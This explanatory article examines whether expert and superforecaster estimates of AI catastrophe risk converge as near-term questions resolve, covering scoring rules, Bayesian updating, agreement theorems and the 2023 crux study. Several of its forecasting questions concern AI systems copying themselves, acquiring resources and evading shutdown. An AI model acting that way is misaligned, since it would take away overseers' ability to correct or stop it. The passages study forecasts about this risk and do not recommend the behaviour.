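# Whether expert forecasts converge after short-term resolvable evidence arrives

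## What it means for forecasts to converge

Forecasts converge when the probabilities that different people or groups give to the same event move closer together. Convergence is most interesting on questions that nobody can settle soon, such as whether nuclear war, a pandemic or artificial intelligence (AI) will devastate humanity this century, because well-informed people start very far apart on them. In 2023, one group of forecasters put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while another put it at 0.12%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had brought the two groups together because they disagreed, and the disagreement remained after eight weeks of discussion (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

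Nobody can prove either group wrong for decades, but many nearer questions will have answers much sooner, and researchers have long hoped that those answers would bring such groups closer to agreement. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, expected public scorekeeping to speed up the "depolarization of probability judgments" once evidence decisively favored one side. Testing that hope requires defining what the forecast numbers represent and what counts as getting closer.

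### Where the numbers come from

A figure like 20% is somebody's judgment, and researchers collect such judgments in two main ways. One is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, would reserve it for decisions that must be made when data are missing or uninformative. An analyst writes questions that a measurement could at least in principle answer, the experts give their estimates (often with a lower and an upper bound), and the analyst or the group combines them. The panels are small. Studies suggest that five to twelve people give a fairly stable average, while one outlier can swing the result of a smaller panel. Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with the quality of judgments about uncertain facts, so eminence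 is a poor basis for choosing experts.

The other way is a forecasting tournament, in which many people forecast the same questions and are scored on the outcomes. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). At the end of each year the project named its top 2% superforecasters and put them in teams with each other. They did not soon fall back toward the average, as some experts had warned they would, which is good evidence that they were skilled and not merely lucky. But superforecasters are generalists, and most of the evidence about this sort of forecasting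 concerns geopolitical events no more than two years away. Nine of the eleven people in the 0.12% group were superforecasters, while the 20% group consisted of specialists.

A tournament needs questions that resolve, meaning that written criteria settle the answer by a set date. One question from the IARPA contests was "Will Bashar al-Assad be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2016?" Ordinary speech is much harder to score. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, and a forecaster who seems to have been wrong can always claim that the event almost happened or is still coming. Vagueness also misleads listeners. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance," which he allegedly took to mean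 higher odds.

The long-run question behind the 20% and the 0.12% also has written criteria. It defined existential catastrophe as human extinction, or as either a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population under one million, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. These criteria are exact, but a forecaster who correctly predicted catastrophe could never collect on a bet. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the general difficulty as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that plainly bear on a distant risk may take decades to resolve, while the relevance of questions that resolve quickly is debatable. Short-term evidence is therefore always a proxy for the long-run outcome, and two groups can disagree about how good a proxy it is.

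Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave Assad a 40% chance of losing power by the end of 2016 scored (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16, because he stayed. Had he fallen, the score would have been (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. (Some versions add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.)

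The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If the AI catastrophe happened, a forecast of 0.12% would score 0.998 and a forecast of 0.01% would score 0.9998, although the second forecaster had called the event twelve times less likely. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic score for extreme risks, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same two forecasts would score −6.7 and −9.2, and a forecast of zero would score minus infinity, which no later score could offset.

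The group figures of 20% and 0.12% are medians. The median is the middle forecast when a group's forecasts are put in order of size, so one extreme answer has little effect on it. It also tends to be more accurate than the individual forecasters in the group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast beat individual forecasters by about one standard deviation of accuracy on the first resolved questions from a tournament the institute ran in 2022. But the choice of average can affect whether two groups appear to converge. During the 2023 study, the skeptical group's median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, toward the other side, while its mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, away from the other side.

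### Three measures of distance

How far apart are 20% and 0.12%? Subtraction gives 19.88 percentage points. Division gives a ratio of about 167.

A further measure starts from odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. A probability of 0.12% means odds of 0.0012/0.9988, or about 1 to 832. The log odds are the logarithm of that fraction:

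log odds of *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For 20% this comes to −1.39 and for 0.12% to −6.72, so the two groups stand 5.34 apart.

These three definitions of convergence differ in substance. The table applies them to the forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected and to two invented cases.

| Pair of forecasts | Percentage points | Ratio | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians at the start: 25% and 0.10% | 24.90 | 250 | 5.81 |
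| Medians at the end: 20% and 0.12% | 19.88 | 167 | 5.34 |
| Means at the start: 28.4% and 0.54% | 27.86 | 53 | 4.29 |
| Means at the end: 23.8% and 0.46% | 23.34 | 52 | 4.21 |
| Invented, good news: 10% and 0.03% | 9.97 | 333 | 5.91 |
| Invented, bad news: 40% and 1.2% | 38.80 | 33 | 4.01 |

The gap between the real medians narrowed by 20% in percentage points, by a third as a ratio, and by only 8% in log odds. The gap between the means narrowed by 16% in percentage points and about 2% in log odds. Both groups' means had fallen, by almost the same amount in log odds.

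In the invented cases, the measures give opposite results. Suppose that both groups start from 20% and 0.12% and then hear reassuring news. The worried group halves its forecast to 10%, and the skeptics cut theirs to a quarter, 0.03%. The gap in percentage points halves, but the ratio doubles and the distance in log odds grows. If alarming news instead moved the groups to 40% and 1.2%, the gap in percentage points would nearly double, while the ratio and the distance in log odds would shrink.

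Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit someone who multiplies a probability by the number of lives at stake to decide how much to spend on prevention. But they hardly reflect even large proportional changes in a forecast near zero. The skeptics could raise their forecast tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, and close only about one point of a gap of nearly twenty. Ratios register such a change, but they depend on whether the forecast is for a catastrophe or for its absence. The same two groups put the chance of *no* catastrophe at 80% and 99.88%, and the ratio between those numbers is only 1.25. The difference in log odds is 5.34 either way. Log odds are also the natural scale for adding up evidence, and the Good Judgment Project's most successful formula used them to combine its forecasts.

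Log odds can also mislead, because they give differences between tiny probabilities a lot of weight, perhaps more than the forecasters themselves would. The lowest forecast among the skeptics was 0.0000001% at the start of the 2023 study and 0.0001% at the end. The difference is 6.9 in log odds, which is more than the gap between the two groups' medians, yet it would matter to almost no practical decision. One skeptic's forecast rose only because the original contained a typing error, and in log odds an error of a few zeros can be larger than a real change of opinion.

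The format of the question can change estimates even more. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. That is a shift of nearly 14 in log odds, over twice the distance between the skeptics and the worried group. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among people who work with probabilities, which seems likely, though how much weaker is unknown. It seems safest to report a gap in both percentage points and log odds, and to be wary of any convergence that appears in only one of them.

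### What can look like convergence

Suppose a gap has narrowed on every measure. The forecasters may still not have learned anything from events.

Forecasters may converge because they have persuaded each other, and some elicitation methods aim for this. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question, see a summary of how their answers compare with the group's, and answer again. The organizers expect the answers to converge after several rounds, although the field has no settled definition of consensus, and studies have set the threshold anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. This convergence doesn't require any new events between rounds. Changing a forecast in response to argument can be reasonable if the arguments are good, but Karger and colleagues warn that teams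 can agree and still be wrong, since they may share a misconception.

Forecasters update on outcomes when a question with a date and written criteria resolves and they revise their long-run forecasts because of the answer. Of the ways a gap can narrow, only this one directly shows that short-term evidence brings experts together. It is hard to isolate because a researcher needs forecasts from the same people before and after the outcome, and some reason to believe that the outcome moved them. The causes can be mixed even in a study built around debate. Six of the eleven worried participants in the 2023 study lowered their forecasts, and three of those six credited how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI, not anything the skeptics had said to them.

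A gap can also close because people leave. If five experts put some risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, their median is 10%. If the two most worried experts drop out, the median falls to 5%, though nobody has changed their mind. This is a real danger in long studies with busy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), began with forecasters from both camps, and a commenter on the institute's announcement gave dropout rates of 19% for the superforecasters and 51% for the experts. Dropout on that scale need not bias the medians, since the people who left may have held much the same views as the people who stayed. To find out, researchers have to follow individuals rather than compare one year's panel with another's. The same caution applies to repeated surveys that recruit new experts each time.

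Finally, the audience may change its estimate while the forecasters keep theirs. Suppose a government minister gives equal weight to the 20% group and the 0.12% group, for an estimate of about 10%. If the skeptics then do better on a run of near-term questions and she raises their weight to 80%, her estimate drops to about 4%, though the gap between the two groups has not changed. Some formal methods include this kind of reweighting. In Cooke's method, another elicitation procedure that Soares and colleagues describe, the analyst tests the experts on questions whose answers can be checked and gives more weight to those who do well. The Good Judgment Project's formula also took account of forecasters' past accuracy.

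For decision-makers, giving more weight to forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions may matter more than whether the experts ever agree. This approach depends on short-run accuracy being a sign of good judgment about distant questions. In the first results from the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, so decision-makers using those scores would have had little reason to favor either the high or the low estimates.

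## When shared evidence should bring forecasters together

Two forecasters who see the same answer to a near-term question will not necessarily converge, even if both reason perfectly. Much depends on whether they agree about what the answer means, which is separate from how worried they were beforehand.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. It takes its simplest form in odds:

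odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the forecast, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Statisticians use "prior" for the forecast before the evidence and "posterior" for the forecast after it.

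Suppose a warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030 if the world is heading for a catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it is not. If the sign appears, the likelihood ratio is 50/10 = 5. A skeptic and a worried forecaster start at 0.1% and 25%, the starting medians of the two groups in the 2023 study. The skeptic's odds rise from 1 to 999 to 5 to 999, or about 0.5%. The worried forecaster's odds rise from 1 to 3 to 5 to 3, or 62.5%. Although they agree on the strength of the evidence, the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to 62.

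In log odds, the gap is still 5.81. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so both forecasters add the same amount, ln 5 = 1.61. This is true of any evidence, however strong, as long as both forecasters assign it the same likelihood ratio.

| Likelihood ratio | Skeptic | Worried forecaster | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
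| 5 | 0.5% | 62.5% | 62.0 | 5.81 |
| 55 | 5.2% | 94.8% | 89.6 | 5.81 |
| 3,000 | 75.0% | 99.9% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 | 5.81 |

As alarming evidence accumulates, the gap between the forecasts widens to about 90 percentage points before it narrows, and it returns to its original width only when the combined likelihood ratio reaches about 3,000. Five independent warning signs with a ratio of 5 each would be enough (5⁵ = 3,125), but near-term questions about the same risk often share causes, so the signs may not be independent. A single sign with a ratio of 10,000 is hard to imagine, because if it had a 50% chance of appearing before a catastrophe, it would need a 1-in-20,000 chance of appearing otherwise.

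Reassuring evidence instead narrows the gap in percentage points. A likelihood ratio of 1/5 would take the two forecasters to 0.02% and 6.25%, shrinking the gap from about 25 points to 6. So two groups who interpret all the evidence the same way can seem to converge in quiet years and diverge after a warning.

### Expected updates must balance

The same arithmetic limits how much forecasters can expect to change their minds. The skeptic in the example gives the warning sign about a 10% chance of appearing. Her forecast rises to 0.5% if it appears and falls to 0.056% if it does not. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.1%, her starting forecast. The worried forecaster gives the sign a 20% chance and would move to 62.5% if it appears or 15.6% if it does not, which average to the original 25%.

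On any question, a Bayesian's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected her forecast to be higher on average next year, she would already have a reason to raise it now.

The skeptic can give herself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. If that chance is *q*, her average future forecast is at least *q* × 1%, since no forecast can fall below zero. That average has to be 0.1%, so *q* cannot exceed 10%, and it can be that high only if her forecast drops to zero in all the other cases. By the same reasoning, she can give herself at most a 0.4% chance of reaching the worried forecaster's 25%. A skeptic who says she will probably be at 1% in a few years should already be at 0.5% or more.

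Each forecaster can still expect the gap to narrow, mostly because the other one moves. The skeptic thinks the sign probably won't appear, so she expects the worried forecaster's forecast to average about 20% once the answer is known. The worried forecaster expects the skeptic's forecast to average 0.14%. Researchers average over possible answers in the same way to find a question's value of information (how much its answer should change one person's forecast) or its value of discrimination (how much its answer should change the gap between two people's forecasts).

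Real people do not always obey this rule. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* calls it the martingale property and argues that ideological sorting makes people's beliefs evolve in ways they could have predicted. Someone who moves among people with strong political views can often guess which way her own will drift. Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that such predictable shifts can be rational, though the argument requires rejecting standard Bayesian assumptions. Whether or not these shifts are rational in politics, the rule is a useful check on forecasters. A forecaster who can foresee the direction of her next revision either has information she has not used yet or expects something other than evidence to change her mind.

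### Two theorems about agreement

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors will come to agree if they watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. This holds even though a shared likelihood ratio never closes the gap in log odds. As evidence accumulates, both forecasts approach 0% or both approach 100%, so the difference in probability vanishes even where the difference in log odds does not.

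The theorem's main condition is that the two people assign zero probability to the same events. (A technical condition is that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up in the usual way.) Under these conditions, both can be certain that after enough observations their probabilities for every future event will be as close as one likes, and will stay close. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes this as a result about agents who are rational "and not too opinionated." People who are too opinionated may never converge. For example, if one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it is 75%, no number of flips will change either person's mind.

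Forecasters of long-run risks may need a lot of shared evidence before they agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially puts the chance of heads at 11%, the other at 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are only about one percentage point apart. But their largest disagreement about any future event is still 23 points, down from 99, and it concerns the share of heads in the very long run. When the simulation drew many different coins from the first person's prior, the largest disagreement still averaged 30 points after 2,000 flips. Disagreement shrank most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the person who had expected mostly heads needed many flips to accept that heads were so rare.

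Forecasters therefore agree about the near term first, which can be a poor guide to whether they will agree about the distant future. Sometimes they never do. QuantEcon constructs an example in which two people's forecasts for any fixed number of coming observations merge, while their forecasts for the whole future stay as far apart as probabilities can be. *Compatible Measures and Merging*, by Lehrer and Smorodinsky, shows that agreement about the near future requires weaker assumptions than agreement about the whole future. Forecasters of catastrophe have far less evidence than 600 flips of one coin would give them. The theorem also allows the decisive observation to arrive only in 2100, when the long-run question resolves anyway.

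In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered people with the same prior but different private evidence, whereas Blackwell and Dubins considered people with different priors and the same evidence. Aumann proved that if people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Two people who tell each other their forecasts and trust each other meet this condition.

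A forecast can reveal the evidence behind it. Suppose two people know nothing about a coin's bias and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange forecasts, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two forecasters can know each other's forecasts and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. In a lottery with four equally likely tickets, Ann and Bob forecast the probability that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 4. Ann learns only whether the winner is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, so her forecast is 1/2 either way. Bob learns only whether the winner is ticket 4. When ticket 1 wins, Bob can rule out ticket 4, so his forecast is 1/3. Ann can deduce his forecast, and Bob knows hers. They still disagree because Bob cannot tell whether Ann knows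 his forecast, since she would not know it if the winner were ticket 3. Bob then announces his 1/3, and Ann repeats her 1/2. If the winner had been ticket 3, his announcement would have lowered her forecast to zero, so Bob can rule out that ticket and change his forecast to 1/2.

The two groups in the 2023 study knew each other's forecasts and continued to disagree widely. If each side believed the other was sincere, either their priors differed or they doubted each other's reasoning. Aumann anticipated both explanations. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people with identical information should hold identical probabilities, so every disagreement must come from a difference in what people know. Aumann saw that his theorem could count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree. He did not think it settled the matter, because they may suspect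 each other of systematic bias. He also concluded that the Delphi method makes sense for pooling information, but not for reconciling "innate" differences in priors.

### When people disagree about what the evidence means

So far the forecasters have agreed on how to read each observation, but in practice they often don't. Finding nuclear residue at one site suggests that a country has a secret weapons program, and finding it at three looks like proof. But if inspectors found residue everywhere they looked, most people would start to suspect the detectors. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, use this example to argue that people learn what signals mean while also learning from them. They prove that even a tiny doubt about that meaning can leave two Bayesians' beliefs far apart, however many signals they see.

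In the central example, a hidden fact is either A or B, and there is an endless series of public signals, each *a* or *b*. For illustration, suppose the first person is almost sure that very close to 70% of the signals will be *a* if the truth is A, and 30% if it is B. The second person expects 72% and 28%. Each also assigns a small probability to the signals being uninformative, in which case they could come in any proportion. The first person starts with a probability of 1/3 for A, and the second starts with 2/3.

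If 70% of the signals turn out to be *a*, the first person becomes almost certain of A. The second expected a different range, so she decides that the signals are uninformative and keeps her probability of A at 2/3. If the figure is 72%, she becomes almost certain of A and the first person stays at 1/3. At most other frequencies, neither learns anything. Their probabilities end up at least 1/3 apart whatever happens. Both could predict this at the start, when each was almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other would not.

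This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. The two people come to agree about future signals, since both can see what share of the signals so far are *a*. They still disagree about the hidden fact, which the signals alone cannot settle. Similarly, a skeptic and a worried forecaster could come to agree on every near-term question and still disagree about the catastrophe.

The example is artificially sharp, since a real person who expected 72% would probably treat 70% as close enough. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that the result depends on how likely people think large surprises are. In one standard version of their model, people with small doubts still come to agree if the probability of a surprise falls off as quickly as it does in a normal distribution, but they may not if it falls off more slowly. The theorem therefore shows that careful people can have lasting disagreements, but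 not that they often do. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that two people's beliefs can draw close for a long period and later move apart, as finer details of the evidence begin to matter.

Disputed evidence can also push people apart immediately. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and becomes more confident that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and becomes less confident. Neither has reasoned badly, because their different beliefs about who is playing white put their likelihood ratios for the same board on opposite sides of 1.

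Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two people's forecasts polarize exactly when the person with the lower forecast has a likelihood ratio below 1 and the person with the higher forecast has a ratio above 1. In their example, two pollsters forecast an election among four candidates from two parties, then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries, which eliminates candidates 2 and 4.

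| | First pollster | Second pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (first party) | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Candidate 2 (first party) | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Candidate 3 (second party) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Candidate 4 (second party) | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| First party wins, before the primaries | 42% | 58% |
| First party wins, after the primaries | 33% | 67% |

The first pollster thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate, and so assigns the news a likelihood ratio of 0.7. The second thinks the party has chosen its stronger candidate, and assigns the same news a ratio of 1.43. After both update, the gap between their forecasts has grown from 17 points to 33.

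In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a reactor breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more confident that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became more confident that it is not. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters expected breakdowns and cared whether the safeguards worked, while the opponents saw any breakdown as a sign of danger. They claim only that the result does not prove the participants irrational, and do not claim to know whether the participants reasoned this way.

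Their own experiment tested the idea more directly. They gave 417 people recruited online a chart of how common four diseases were, in two classes, and then two contradictory test results for a patient. They varied the results so that, under Bayes' rule, people should have become more confident in the first diagnosis, become less confident, or not changed their confidence. Among participants who were also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more confident when they should have, compared with 22% when their confidence should not have changed. Among those not asked, the most common response when confidence should have risen was to become *less* confident. People therefore responded only partly to the structure of the evidence, and probably not all polarization among forecasters is rational.

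The same mathematics applies to convergence, because people who share a likelihood ratio always move their estimates in the same direction. If an event leads the worried forecasters to lower their estimates and the skeptics to raise theirs, the two groups must have read it differently. The same is true if the event drives them apart. Jern and colleagues point out that any set of assumptions that makes it rational for two people to move toward each other would also make it rational for them to polarize if their starting beliefs were changed.

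### Outcomes that both sides expected equally

Some near-term questions cannot bring forecasters closer together on the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that an outcome has probability *a* if the catastrophe is coming and *b* if it is not. A person who puts the catastrophe at *p* will then forecast the outcome at *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If the two people's values of *p* differ, their forecasts differ by the gap between those values multiplied by (*a* − *b*). If their forecasts are still equal, *a* must equal *b*, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and learning the outcome changes neither person's *p*.

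Such an outcome also doesn't help an onlooker decide which of the two forecasters to trust. She can apply Bayes' rule to the forecasters themselves by dividing the probability one gave the outcome by the probability the other gave it. Her relative trust in them should change only if those probabilities differed, and even then often by less than she might hope. In the warning sign example, the worried forecaster gave the sign a 20% chance and the skeptic about 10%. An onlooker who trusted them equally beforehand should favor the worried forecaster by two to one if the sign appears, but the skeptic by only 53 to 47 if it does not.

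When the two sides interpret the outcome differently, however, it can change the gap between them even if they gave it the same probability. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give a claim probabilities of 10% and 90% and who both regard a coin as fair. Both give a 50% chance to a "match," meaning that the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or that it lands tails and the claim is false. If the coin lands heads, a match requires the claim to be true, so the first person's probability of a match falls to 10% and the second's rises to 90%. Neither has learned anything about the claim. They already disagreed about it, but discovering that in advance would have required asking them what they would conclude from heads.

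## What forecasters say would change their minds

Researchers can ask people in advance how the answer to a near-term question would affect their long-run forecasts. People respond with conditional forecasts, which are the probabilities they give to one event assuming another has happened. With enough of these, researchers can estimate how much the near-term question matters to a long-run disagreement, years before anyone knows the answer. A question is called a crux if its answer would change somebody's long-run forecast.

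### Measuring a crux before it resolves

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does she would raise her forecast to 28%. Call the catastrophe U (for "ultimate question") and the crux C. Her forecast for the remaining case follows from these three numbers, because her two possible future forecasts have to average out to her present one:

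P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)] = (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The value of information (VOI) is how much Alice can expect the answer to improve her logarithmic score on U. Suppose C happens and she moves to 28%. If 28% is the right figure, she will score better on average than if she had stayed at 20%. Statisticians call the size of that improvement the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new forecast *p* and an old forecast *q* it is

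KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The VOI averages this over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, moving from 20% to 28% is worth 0.00797 and moving from 20% to 15.7% is worth 0.00267. Weighting these values by the probability of each move, 35% and 65% respectively, gives a value of information (VOI) of 0.0045.

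The value of 0.0045 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the most Alice could learn from any question. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her on average, and 0.0045 is 2.08% of that. This maximum depends on a person's starting forecast. For a typical skeptic, who starts at 0.1%, it is only 0.0034, which is less than this one crux is worth to Alice. Percentages of the maximum are therefore a fairer way to compare the two camps.

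The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. Their disagreement, D, is the KL divergence from the first forecast to the second plus the divergence from the second to the first. With a little algebra, this turns out to be the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log odds, so it combines two of the measures of distance introduced earlier. Then

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it does not]

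The two people usually disagree about P(C) as well, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means the answer should bring their forecasts closer together (a convergent crux), and a negative VOD means it should move them further apart (a divergent crux).

In an ideal convergent crux, one person might put the catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, but both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it did not. They differ because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether the growth occurred would remove 99.3% of their disagreement about the catastrophe.

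### The search for cruxes in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions like that in April and May 2023. They recruited eleven skeptics who had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and eleven worried participants whom they expected to forecast more than 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, reports a version of this research along with a second study.

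Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the 33 most promising into forecasting questions that would resolve by 2030 and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. Four questions, some reworked from the first 33, got about an hour each.

The camps' forecasts barely changed, and misunderstanding does not seem to be the reason. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each camp's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. The worried participants knew that the skeptics thought it very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long chains of theory. Participants may still have lacked a deeper understanding that takes longer than eight weeks to develop.

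In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had joined similar projects to test rival theories said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41% said that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had new studies of their own, while the forecasters of 2023 had mostly each other's arguments. It is therefore not very surprising that the forecasters did not change their views. Their statements about future evidence are more informative.

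### Different camps, different cruxes

The table shows some of the questions, all of which should be settled by about 2030. The VOI columns give each camp's median as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove for the median pair of one skeptic and one worried participant.

| Question | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: VOI | Worried: chance | Worried: VOI | VOD |
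|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.15% | 30% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| Evaluators find AI able to replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 0.90% | 25% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.45% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0% | 20% | 2.43% | −10.33% |
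| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0% | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 0.01% | 5% | 1.51% | −1.95% |
| US growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0.09% |
| US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 10% | 0% | 80% | 0% | −0.03% |

For each camp, the most informative near-term crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most from a shift among superforecasters, and the worried group from a shift among researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither camp put much trust in the other's preferred group. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecast at all if those researchers changed their minds. One of the seven, called Gus in the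 study, said of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me."

Forecasters probably thought that if someone whose reasoning they trusted had changed their mind by 2030, there would be good evidence for the change. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that they were planning simply to follow their friends. That reasoning is sensible, but it makes these questions less useful than their scores suggest, because we learn that a skeptic expects to be persuaded by whatever persuades other skeptics, but not what that would be.

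The other high scorers are more concrete. The skeptics thought that AI was unlikely to want to kill everyone and would find it hard to do, so they would learn something from progress in lethal technology and evidence of AI seeking power. The worried group cared more about whether researchers could solve alignment. Both camps gave a 5% chance of an agreed theoretical solution. With such a solution, the median worried participant's risk estimate would drop to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1%.

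Six questions had no value to the median participant in either camp, including some that come up often in arguments about AI. One was about economic growth. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and others pointed out that the United States had grown by over 4% a year in the late 1990s without AI. Another question was whether AI alone would write five published review articles and five top-ten phone apps. Questions about AI's skill at coding and novel mathematics also had no value to the median skeptic, and less than half a percent of the maximum value to the median worried participant.

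A question's score of zero can reflect its wording more than its topic. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown, a tendency called instrumental convergence. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this tendency scored zero. One worried participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce to mean much.

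Some events would change forecasts a great deal but score low on value of information (VOI) because forecasters think they are very unlikely. One question described an AI-caused disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, followed within three years by another ten times larger. The median skeptic would raise their forecast to 1.3% if this happened, thirteen times the starting forecast, but gave it only a 0.25% chance of happening. VOI is the right measure for someone choosing which questions to track in order to learn something. A government that wants to know which events should alarm it would be better served by a list of those that would raise forecasts the most, however unlikely they are.

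### The best convergent crux

The question with the most potential to bring skeptics and worried participants closer together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild." It was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one worried participant. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

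The median pair on this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was worried.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 5.00 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 4.81 |

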